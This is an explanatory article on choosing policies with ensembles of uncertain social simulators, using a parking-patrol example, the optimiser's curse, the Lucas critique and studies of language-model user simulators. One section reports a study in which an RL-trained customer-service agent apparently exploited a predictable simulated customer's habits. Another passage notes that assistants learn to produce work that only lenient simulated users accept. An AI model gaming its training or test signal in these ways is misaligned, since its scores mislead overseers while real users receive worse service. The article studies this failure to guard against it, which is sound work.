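# Robust and pessimistic policy optimisation over ensembles of uncertain social simulators

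## Why a policy tuned to one simulated society can fail in the real one

Robust and pessimistic policy optimisation is a group of methods for choosing a policy using computer models of human behaviour when no single model can be fully trusted. These models, called social simulators, take a policy and predict a population's behaviour and outcomes. Economists build them to model taxpayers, epidemiologists to model people under a lockdown, and software developers to model the pupils or customers who will use a tutoring program or a chat assistant. An optimiser, a program that searches for the policy with the highest score, can then try thousands of policies in a simulator without putting anyone at risk.

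The simplest procedure is to fit one simulator, called the nominal simulator, to past data as closely as possible and then optimise the policy as if that simulator were true. But the policies that score highest in simulation tend to do so partly because of the simulator's mistakes. The methods in this field therefore use an ensemble, a finite collection of simulators that are all possible descriptions of the same society.

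### A city that enforces a parking ban

An imaginary city bans parking in its bus lanes, and each month its transport office decides how many hours of patrol to pay for without knowing exactly how drivers will respond. The office can observe the share of drivers who obeyed the ban last month, which it sorts into five bands, from below 60 per cent to above 90 per cent. The band is the *state*, the description of the situation on which the decision depends. The *action* is the number of patrol hours, which can be 0, 100, 200 or 400. The *reward* is the month's score, here the value in euros of the time that bus passengers save, minus the cost of the patrols. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "400 hours if compliance is below 80 per cent, otherwise 100".

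For each band and patrol level, a simulator of this city contains the probability that next month's compliance will fall in each of the five bands. The states, actions, rewards and these transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of problems in which one decision changes the situation for the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that next month depends only on the present state and action. If drivers remember last year's crackdown, the assumption fails unless the office adds that memory to the state.

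The office cares about more than one month, so it adds up the rewards, and it gives later ones less weight by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The score of a policy π in a simulator M is

J_M(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of successive months and E is the average over the random course of events in M. At γ = 0.99 a month, a euro saved a year from now counts for about 89 cents. The office wants to maximise the same sum in the real city, J_real(π), but it can compute only J_M(π).

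Research models have the same parts on a larger scale. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten agents gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner taxes their income. The planner's action is a set of tax rates for the coming year. It observes trades but not the agents' skills, and its reward is the change in a measure of social welfare, discounted over ten simulated tax years.

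### From a small error to a bad policy

Suppose the transport office fitted its simulator to three years of records in which patrols never fell below 100 hours a month. The simulator reproduces those years well, but its prediction for months with no patrols is a guess. It predicts that compliance would fall by one percentage point a month, when in the real city it would fall by ten. This error does no harm while the office compares policies similar to its past ones, because none of them sets patrols to zero.

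An optimiser tries all 1,024 policies that four patrol levels in five bands allow (4⁵). One of them pays for 400 hours whenever compliance is below 80 per cent and for nothing at other times. This policy gets the top score because, in the simulator, a single burst of enforcement lifts compliance to 90 per cent, and compliance then decays so slowly that the office needs only about one burst a year. In the real city, the effect of each burst wears off in a month, and the city pays for 400 hours about every second month. The lost part of the score is an instance of simulator exploitation, which is an optimiser's gain in simulated score that comes from the simulator's errors and vanishes in the real system. The search picked this policy without being designed to look for the wrong coefficient, because it ranks policies by score and the wrong coefficient raised this policy's score more than the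 others'. A tester can run the same kind of search on purpose to find the policy that a simulator misjudges most.

Errors in transition probabilities also build up over time. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a bound for chat assistants that learn by talking to simulated users, and the mathematics carries over to the city. Let δ_t be the average distance between the simulated and the real probabilities for what happens next at step t, measured as the sum of absolute differences, and let R be the largest reward that a single step can bring. For a fixed policy over H steps, without discounting,

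|J_real(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ R × [ Hδ₀ + (H−1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1} ].

Early errors matter more because they affect every later month. If the simulator misplaces one percentage point of probability each month, so that δ = 0.02, the gap is at most 1.56R over a year, which is 13 per cent of the largest possible total. Over five years it is at most 36.6R, or 61 per cent. Actual gaps may be far smaller. δ_t is averaged over the situations that the policy brings about in the real system, so a good fit to past records limits the gap only for policies that lead to situations like the past ones. An unconstrained optimiser can choose policies that lead to different situations.

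### The optimiser's curse

The city's simulator had an obvious hole in its data, but exploitation can occur without one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates is enough to produce an overestimate on average.

Write v(i) for the true value of policy i and V(i) for its simulated value, and suppose that every V(i) is right on average. If the office picks one policy in advance and then simulates it, it should expect neither a pleasant nor an unpleasant surprise. Now let the office simulate all of them and choose the policy w with the highest V, while b is the policy that is truly best. Then

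V(w) − v(w) ≥ V(w) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The left inequality holds because no policy is truly better than b, and the right one holds because no policy has a higher estimate than w. The last term is zero on average because the office did not select b by its estimate. So the first term, the amount by which the chosen policy is overrated, is at least zero on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form.

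The overrating grows with the number of candidates. If n policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the overrating is the expected maximum of those n errors. Smith and Winkler give 0.56s for two candidates, 0.85s for three and 1.54s for ten. For larger numbers, Chen and Tyler (1999) offer the approximation s·Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It yields about 2.5s for 100 candidates and 3.2s for 1,000, and the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) agrees to the first decimal. If the office's error on a policy's yearly value has a standard deviation of 50,000 euros, the estimate for the best-looking of 1,000 equally good policies will be too high by about 160,000 euros on average.

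The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates. By the same formula, it reaches a little under 5s with a million candidates, so under these assumptions a larger search does less harm than a larger s. Real simulators do worse than the formula predicts when some policies have much larger errors than others, because the search tends to favour the policies that the simulator evaluates least reliably. Suppose ten policies are equally good, but the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for nine of them and 5 for the tenth, which is untried. The untried policy then ranks first nearly four times in ten, compared with one time in ten if the errors were equal.

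Two other departures from the simple case help the office. First, errors that all candidates share cancel out in the comparison: if the simulator overstates fare income by the same sum under every policy, the ranking doesn't change. Many of the city's 1,024 policies differ from one another in a single band, so their errors are far from independent and 3.2s is too high for them. Second, when the candidates' true values differ, the truly best policy is often the one chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the overrating for three policies with equally spaced true values at 0.85s when the values are equal, 0.54s when they are one s apart and 0.07s when they are three s apart. The chance of choosing the truly best policy rises from 33 to 73 to 98 per cent across these cases. These figures replace those in the original article, which gave 0.22s for the middle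 case because of a mistake in the article's own simulation.

Overrating a policy does not always lead to a worse choice. When all candidates are equally good, the chosen policy does worse than the office expected, but no other candidate would have done better. In the middle case, the office picks an inferior policy 27 per cent of the time and cannot tell from its own figures that it has done so.

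Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement, averaging it with a prior estimate formed before the analysis, and choosing by the resulting average. This removes the curse if the probability distributions are right. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions should come from, which is hard to answer for social simulators. The office can reduce the error from random variation by running the simulator more often, but extra runs neither reduce nor reveal an error in the model.

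### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and changed behaviour

Model errors differ in how they can be corrected. Parameter error is a wrong number in an equation of the right form. For example, the office may believe that 100 extra patrol hours raise compliance by four points when the true figure is two. More data of the same kind narrow the range of plausible values, and until then the office can write down that range and take it into account.

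Structural error means that the simulator's equations leave something out. The simulator might treat each driver as deciding alone, while drivers in the real city warn one another of patrols through a phone app. No values of the existing parameters will reproduce this behaviour, although well-chosen values may hide the error while the app has few users. Even if an office reports a range for every parameter, every combination of values within those ranges may still be wrong.

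The remaining source of error is that people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models computed the next period's economy from the current one, the policy variables, random shocks and a set of parameters θ. Analysts estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they simulated alternative policies. But θ summarises how firms and households make decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy rule changes those expectations and therefore changes θ. Lucas concluded that a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still be worthless for comparing policies, because the comparison holds θ fixed.

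Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows the size of the effect. Earlier work had estimated how much such a credit would raise firms' desired stock of equipment, assuming that firms regard any credit as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to disappear have a reason to invest now. Lucas calculated the response when the credit switches on and off at random with probabilities that firms know. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect it would have if firms thought it was permanent. In the extreme case, where credits are frequent but always brief, the effect is about 7 times as large. Lucas treated these figures as orders of magnitude. The calculations assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

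In the parking case, the three years of records cover a period when drivers could expect a patrol in any month. Under the optimised policy, patrols stop whenever compliance is high, and drivers who notice this will adjust their parking to it. The office cannot estimate their response from the old records, and an ensemble of twenty simulators fitted to those records would lack the same information.

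Lucas proposed modelling θ as a function of the policy rule. He thought this feasible for rules that the government announces and people understand, but saw no hope of forecasting the response to unannounced, improvised changes. Zheng and colleagues take a related approach, in which simulated taxpayers learn new behaviour each time the planner changes the rates. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique. That is fair as far as fixed behavioural parameters go, but the model of learning is still uncertain. The simulated taxpayers rationally maximise their own utility, and it is uncertain how real people learn about a tax and respond to it. The study itself includes a warning against applying its conclusions to any actual economy.

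### An experiment with simulated customers

Real policy-makers can rarely watch exploitation develop, because they don't know the true score of each intermediate policy. Language models make a substitute experiment possible, in which one model plays the population during training and another plays it in the test. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Baidu and Tsinghua University, reported in *LOGIGEN*.

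Their policies are language models that act as customer-service agents. They talk to a customer, look things up in a database and change its records, for example to cancel a booking. A second language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. A program judges success by comparing the final database with the correct one. In training, the agent earns reward as the records move closer to the target and loses some when it breaks a rule. Zeng and colleagues suspected that an agent could still exploit the simulated customer's habits by learning which phrasings draw out extra hints or convenient replies.

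To test this, they trained two copies of Qwen-32B on a subset of their tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, differing only in temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's word choice is. At 0.1 the customer was nearly deterministic, and at 1.0 its replies varied much more. They then measured both agents at successive points in training on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

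The agent trained with the predictable customer looked better during training, since its reward rose faster and settled higher. When tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, it kept its high scores to the end. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell, and on the retail tasks they peaked at around step 600 to 700 before dropping sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. A team that watched only the training reward would have chosen the wrong agent and trained it past its best point.

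The low-temperature agent's scores fell only when the customer changed. If the agent had simply deteriorated in training, its scores would also have fallen with the original customer.

Zeng and colleagues present this result only as curves, with no table of scores for the comparison and no mention of repeated runs, so the size of the effect and its variation between runs are unclear. They infer exploitation from the shape of the curves without showing the phrasings the agent is supposed to have learned. An agent that had merely grown used to a narrow range of replies would produce similar curves. GPT-4.1 is also a stand-in for human customers, with its own patterns of response. The study's headline result calls for the same caution. The full training method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40.7 to 79.5 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both the training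 and the test.

Wang and colleagues describe a more specific fault in simulated users. A language model that is only prompted to act as a user tends to accept wrong answers and to give away the correct one too early. A person would send back a badly edited document, but the simulated user may praise it. The assistant then learns to produce work that only such a user would accept.

### Three families of remedy

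Zeng and colleagues recommend more varied simulated users, including different underlying models, different personas and users who interrupt or make mistakes. The higher temperature they used is a mild form of the first remedy, domain randomisation, which trains one policy on simulators whose parameters change at random from run to run. A policy that relies on compliance decaying slowly then earns little reward in runs where it decays fast.

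Worst-case planning starts with an uncertainty set, which contains every simulator the policy should be protected against. Each policy gets the score it earns in the simulator where it does worst. If the set includes a city where compliance collapses as soon as patrols stop, the policy of patrolling in occasional bursts gets the score it would earn there.

A disagreement penalty lowers the simulated reward wherever the simulators in an ensemble make different predictions. Simulators fitted to the same three years will mostly make similar predictions for months with 100 patrol hours, but their predictions for months with none may differ widely. The penalty therefore makes the untried option of no patrols less attractive, even if no one knows which prediction is right.

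## Assembling the set of simulators

All three remedies need more than one simulator, and the protection they give depends on how those simulators differ. A transport office with one fitted model of its drivers can make a hundred more in an afternoon, but most of the quick methods vary only one source of error.

### Ways to obtain members

The easiest simulators to make are copies of one model with different parameter values. Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what the office believed about the parameters beforehand. This produces a posterior distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of parameter values. The office draws fifty combinations at random and runs each one as a simulator. If patrol effects of two and four points fit the records about equally well, both values will turn up among the draws. The draws also preserve relationships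 between parameters, so if a strong patrol effect fits the records only alongside fast decay, the two appear together. This method covers parameter error but not structural error, and it can understate the uncertainty outside the range of the data. For example, a straight line fitted to months with 100 to 400 patrol hours has a fairly narrow margin of error when extended to zero hours, regardless of how real drivers would behave without patrols.

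The bootstrap, which refits the simulator to resampled data, needs no prior. The office draws 36 months at random from its 36 months of records, putting each one back before the next draw, and fits the simulator to the result. Some months are drawn several times and about 36 per cent are left out. If one month's errors carry over into the next, the office should draw runs of consecutive months instead. Fifty such refits cover the chance variation in the records, but none of them can use data from a month without patrols, because the records contain no such month.

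Neural networks add another source of variation, because training from different random starting weights produces different functions. These networks usually make similar predictions where data are plentiful and diverge where data are sparse, so their disagreement is a rough sign that the optimiser has moved beyond what the data cover well. Disagreement can miss this, however, because the networks share an architecture and a training set and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

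An analyst can also vary the inputs deliberately, without claiming to know how probable each value is. In *Reopening California*, Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) stress-tested 78 strategies for lifting Covid-19 restrictions under a wide range of uncertain assumptions. They found that plans with fixed case thresholds might work less well than plans whose thresholds change over time. In the parking case, a set built this way could include a rapid collapse in compliance, which the records neither support nor rule out.

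Covering structural error requires simulators with different equations, and the usual way to get them is to ask different people to build them. One team might model drivers who weigh the fine against the chance of a patrol, another might model habit, and a third might include the drivers' warning app.

Where language models play the population, the office can replace the underlying model, which is a stronger step than changing only the characters. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers, each with a biography, an occupation and a skill level. All the workers ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they amount to a single simulator, and any misconception about work and taxes in that model can affect every worker.

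### Ten similar members or two different ones

Suppose that K simulators predict the effect of a policy, that each one's error has variance v, and that any two errors have correlation r. Each error then splits into a part common to all members, with variance rv, and a part of the member's own, with variance (1−r)v. Averaging the K predictions leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the other part by K:

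variance of the mean's error = v × [ r + (1−r)/K ].

The predictions differ from one another only through the members' own parts, so the spread that the office can see is v(1−r) on average.

With v = 1, r = 0.6 and K = 10, the true error variance is 0.64 and the visible spread is 0.40. An office that treated the ten members as independent would underestimate the error even more, because it would divide 0.40 by ten and expect an error variance of 0.04. In standard deviations, it would expect the mean to be off by about 0.2 when the typical error is 0.8.

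The table gives the error variance of the mean for other cases, again with v = 1.

| Correlation r | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members | Visible spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Two members with r = 0.2 reach 0.60, which no number of members with r = 0.6 can beat. The more alike the members are, the less their predictions spread, so the worst ensembles look the most certain. The office can't determine r from the predictions alone, because a spread of 0.40 could come from small independent errors or large common ones. It needs real outcomes to tell which.

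*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used such outcomes to measure the errors of language models that forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, averaging the three models removes 15 per cent of the error variance, while averaging three people with r = 0.2 would remove 53 per cent. Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction, so 0.77 doesn't measure shared misconceptions alone. The three models are also several generations old, and forecasting an election is a different task from simulating a voter.

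All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The formula omits this kind of error because it assumes that errors average to zero. A bias b shared by every member adds b² to the mean's squared error but does not change the spread.

When ensemble members share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 per cent of cases on average. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Averaging requires most members to be roughly right, but worst-case planning requires only one to be close to the truth, so an ensemble whose majority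 vote is inaccurate may still protect well against bad outcomes. A multiple-choice test exaggerates this advantage, because fifteen models can easily cover a handful of options, whereas a society can respond to a policy in far more ways.

### Seventeen models of one county

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes how sixteen teams used seventeen models in the summer of 2020 to assess when a US county of about 100,000 people should reopen its non-essential workplaces. The teams compared four options: stay closed for six months, reopen when new daily cases fell to 5 per cent of their peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. For each option, every team supplied probability distributions for infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days closed.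 Ten of the models divided the population into compartments such as susceptible and infected, and five simulated individuals.

The models ranked the options in largely the same order. Staying closed was best for health, followed by the 5 per cent rule, the two-week rule and immediate reopening. The main exception was the chance of a new outbreak, for which the order differed in some models. The estimates themselves varied far more than the rankings. Immediate reopening led to the most infections in every model, but the estimated number ranged widely. In the combined results, the median was 48,100 infections with immediate reopening and 8,527 with continued closure. A typical single model captured less than half of the uncertainty in the combined distribution.

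Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings. Part of the consistency is probably built in, because in any model where contact spreads the virus, more contact at work means more infections. A ranking on health alone doesn't settle the decision, because the order reversed for days closed, with 184 days under continued closure and medians of 129 and 96 under the two intermediate rules. To choose, a county must decide how many infections a day of business is worth, and it then needs to know the sizes of the differences between policies as well as their order. The transport office faces the same kind of trade-off between patrol costs and passengers' time.

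Some of the early disagreement came from misunderstandings rather than from different views of the epidemic. In the first round, the teams gave very different figures for the days of closure under the option of staying closed, because they had counted from different start dates. After a discussion of the anonymous results, they all gave the same figure. The discussion also led the organisers to change an option that reopened workplaces at 1 per cent of peak cases, because several models never reached that level. An office that skips this discussion may choose a more cautious policy to guard against differences that come only from a misunderstanding.

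Shea and colleagues later compared the ensemble with 84 real counties that had kept restrictions in place. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the middle half reported between 27 and 71. The ensemble's median was 73, with an interquartile range of 12 to 228. The comparison supports the forecast for continued closure, but it doesn't test the forecasts for the other three options or the ranking of the four.

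### How closely simulated users resemble people

The median team spent 64 working hours building a model for the county study. Adding another language model to an ensemble takes minutes, so building the whole set from language models could save a lot of time. Several measurements from 2026 suggest how useful such members are.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. Its index of similarity to people runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components: style, how the customer gives out information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the ratings given afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 per cent had three words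 or fewer, against 29 per cent of the human customers' messages, and 49 per cent were polite, against 15 per cent.

These differences changed the results. The same service agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with human customers, but in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models gave figures above the human one, so a policy-maker who took the worst case over only those models would still be too optimistic. Adding models trained specially to imitate users would widen the range, because they gave success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute those lower rates to trouble in following the role-play instructions. The human standard is also limited, because the participants lived in the United States and were acting out a customer's problem rather than their own.

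Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared populations of real and simulated users. A language model described how the user behaved in each of 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and in simulated conversations with the same goals. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between two groups of real users was 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. Among the 24 simulators, the lowest divergence from real users was 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing, and the simulator that scored 0.41 had been trained on the same collection of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, missed terse and commanding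 users and simulated effusive ones with no real counterpart.

The study is also relevant to the value of r. In 30 per cent of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, so many simulators were closer to one another than any was to people. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing gemma-4-31B-it with the similar Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the gap from 0.297 for gemma alone to 0.346. But Haiku was also much weaker than gemma, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

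Simulated search users and pupils also differ from real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the passages that a real user's did. Yet when the language model judged document relevance, the resulting ranking of retrieval systems was much like that of NIST, the US standards institute, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. A model may therefore be adequate for comparing systems even if it imitates their users poorly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models told to act as young pupils easily solved vocabulary and inference tasks that real pupils find hard. A lesson plan optimised on these simulated pupils would spend too little time on the difficult parts.

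### Richer personas

A common response is to give each simulated person a fuller description. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim*, none of the rewritten prompts made the simulator hard for a classifier to recognise. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random simulated session as more artificial than a random real one, stayed at 0.85 or above, where guessing gives 0.5.

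More detail can also make the simulated people more alike, so an office that adds it to diversify its simulated drivers may end up with less variety. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one Qwen model, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas fell by about 60 per cent. In marketing tasks, the short personas predicted behaviour with 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.7 per cent for customer profiles written by experts and 52.7 per cent for automatically generated ones.

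The better results come from methods that fit personas to real conversations. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a search over programs that write personas. The search keeps the programs whose simulated users behave most like recorded people and cover the widest range of them. On retail tasks, a classifier gave the standard simulator's conversations an average probability of 11 per cent of being human, compared with 29 per cent for personas written from a single prompt, 78 per cent for personas from the search and 95 per cent for real people. In a blind test, sixteen judges judged the simulated users from the search to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the standard simulator.

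*PersonaForge* (2026) reports a similar result for detailed personas. Judges identified these simulated users as human 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for real users. Removing some of the persona's components lowered the figure to 66 per cent, but with sixteen transcripts per condition, that six-point difference is about one transcript. The evidence as a whole favours collecting real conversations over writing longer biographies. However, judging whether a simulated customer seems human in conversation does not test whether it would respond to a new refund policy as a real customer would.

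### Weighting members and dropping them

Shea and colleagues gave each team equal weight and split one team's share between its two models. Weighting by team limits the influence of near-copies. For example, if three models each have error variance 1, and two are identical while the third is independent, weighting the models equally gives their mean an error variance of about 0.56. Giving the identical pair half the weight and the third model the other half lowers it to 0.50.

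Weighting simulators by past accuracy can reduce an ensemble to what is effectively a single member. The Bayesian rule multiplies each member's prior weight by the probability it assigned to the records. Suppose simulators A and B start with equal weights, and A typically gives each month's outcome 1.1 times the probability that B does. After 36 months, A's weight is about 31 times B's, or 97 per cent of the total. This is appropriate if one of the two simulators is correct. If both are wrong, A may have gained its weight by tracking school holidays better, which has no bearing on patrols. Shea and colleagues regard equal weights as a robust default and suggest updating them when the same decision recurs.

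Worst-case planning ignores the weights, so one member can determine the policy. Deciding which members to keep therefore needs more care. The office should first correct plain mistakes, such as a miscounted start date, and then drop any member that still cannot reproduce the past. It can check this by simulating its three recorded years a thousand times, with the patrols it actually ran, and seeing whether the real compliance figures fall within the range of the runs. It should not drop a member for being unlike the others or for giving a favoured policy a low score. Setting the rule for dropping members before anyone has seen an optimised policy removes the temptation to drop one for these reasons.

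A low score on a single test of realism is a weak reason to drop a simulator from the set. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, but in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison it came within 0.001 of the simulator closest to real users.

### Fit under old policies and new ones

Even a simulator that passes every test against the records may be wrong about the policy under consideration. For example, two simulators of the city might differ only in whether compliance falls by one point or ten points a month without patrols. If every recorded month had patrols, both simulators assign the same probability to the records, and weighting them by accuracy will keep their weights equal no matter how many years of such data are collected.

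The Lucas critique applies even when each patrol level is familiar, because the rule is new. Karten and colleagues make a related objection to a standard formula for the best income tax, which assumes a fixed response of taxable income to tax rates. Their simulated workers therefore readjust their hours after every tax change. The workers' skills come from a curve fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey, and the curve closely matches US incomes across four orders of magnitude. But matching incomes under today's taxes is no evidence that the workers would respond correctly to different taxes. To show that, the simulated change in hours would have to resemble the change that followed a real tax reform.

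Records from around a policy change are more useful than a long run of records under a constant policy. If the office doubled its patrols in month 20, it can fit each simulator to the first 19 months and compare the predictions with what happened next. A simulator that correctly predicts the response to this increase may still be wrong about the removal of all patrols, which is a larger change in the opposite direction.

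Where no such episode exists, the office has to add the missing behaviour by hand. It can add members in which compliance without patrols falls by one, three, five or ten points a month, with and without drivers who warn one another. How far it extends that range depends on how cautious it wants to be, but no member will include a reaction that nobody has thought of.

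## Choosing what to optimise across the set

An ensemble gives each policy one score per simulator, but an optimiser needs a single number to rank policies. Different ways of reducing the scores to one number can lead to different policies, even with the same simulators.

Suppose the transport office has four simulators and three candidate policies. Policy A is occasional bursts of patrols, policy B is light patrols all year, and policy C is the present patrols. In the first simulator, compliance falls slowly when patrols stop, and in the fourth it collapses at once. The scores are averages over many runs, in hundreds of thousands of euros a year. C has the same score in all four simulators because they all fit the records of what the present patrols achieve.

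| Policy | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Simulator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

J_k(π) is the score of policy π in simulator k. The weighted average is Σ w_k J_k(π), where the weights w_k add up to 1. The worst case is the smallest J_k(π). Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over a stated worst fraction of cases, here the worse half of the simulators. Regret in simulator k is the best score any candidate achieves there minus J_k(π), and the minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in the four simulators are 10, 9, 8 and 5, so B's regrets are 2, 2, 1 and 1.

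| Objective | A | B | C | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |
| CVaR, worst half | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 4 | 2 | 5 | B |

### Averages and their weights

The case for averaging comes from the theory of expected utility. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) derives the theory from conditions on consistent preferences. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, if an office would prefer A to B after learning that drivers warn one another, and also after learning that they don't, it should prefer A before it knows. A person who meets all the conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every possibility and maximised the average utility. If the office considers the four simulators equally probable, and an extra euro is worth the same to it at every score, it should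 choose A.

Averaging can still be cautious. If the city cares more about the difference between scores of 1 and 4 than between scores of 7 and 10, the office can convert the scores into utilities that rise more slowly as the scores increase. With square roots as utilities and equal weights, B averages 2.53 and A 2.50, so the office would choose B.

The weights are harder to defend. If the office gives simulator 4 a weight of 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, A's average score falls to 5.8 and B's to 6.0. The office's records can't settle the weights because they include no month without patrols. Savage accepted that judgements of probability are often vague, and wrote that he might not trust his own well enough to act on an average computed from them.

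But the office needs to know the weights only well enough to make the decision. If it gives simulator 4 up to a third of the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three, A has the highest average. Two officials who put simulator 4's weight at 10 and 30 per cent can therefore agree on A, but if they put it at 20 and 50 per cent, they will have to settle the disagreement or use another objective.

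### The worst case over simulators or over weights

A well-known argument for worst-case choice starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the bet is correct. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No probabilities fit these preferences, because black and red in the second urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one.

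Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person considers a set of probability distributions and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and every mixture is possible. A bet on drawing black is then worth nothing to this person, because all the balls may be red.

They proved that this rule follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, two of which set it apart from ordinary expected utility. Certainty-independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome leaves their order unchanged. Uncertainty aversion requires that a random mixture of two equally preferred options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide between black and red gives an even chance of $100 whatever the second urn contains. The proof shows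 that cautious preferences can be consistent, but the office still has to choose which distributions to include, and anyone who rejects uncertainty aversion need not accept the rule.

The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that it ignores every simulator but one. If A scored 1,000 in each of the first three simulators and still 1 in the fourth, the office would choose C. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can be milder because it takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions, which here are weightings of the simulators. If the set includes every possible weighting, the rule again judges each policy by its worst simulator, and the office chooses C. If each weight must be between 10 and 40 per cent, the lowest averages are 5.5 for A, 5.9 for B and 5 for C, and the office chooses B. Other sets use a measure such as relative entropy to limit how far the weights can move from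 a starting point.

Savage thought the plain worst-case rule was untenable because it can make evidence useless. In his example, a person suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. Suppose a free test is wrong one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, following the test leads to an average loss of 1.45, compared with a certain loss of 1 from replacing the ladder. A person using the worst-case rule therefore replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. Under minimax regret, the person follows the test, because the largest regret is then 0.45, compared with 2 for replacing the ladder.

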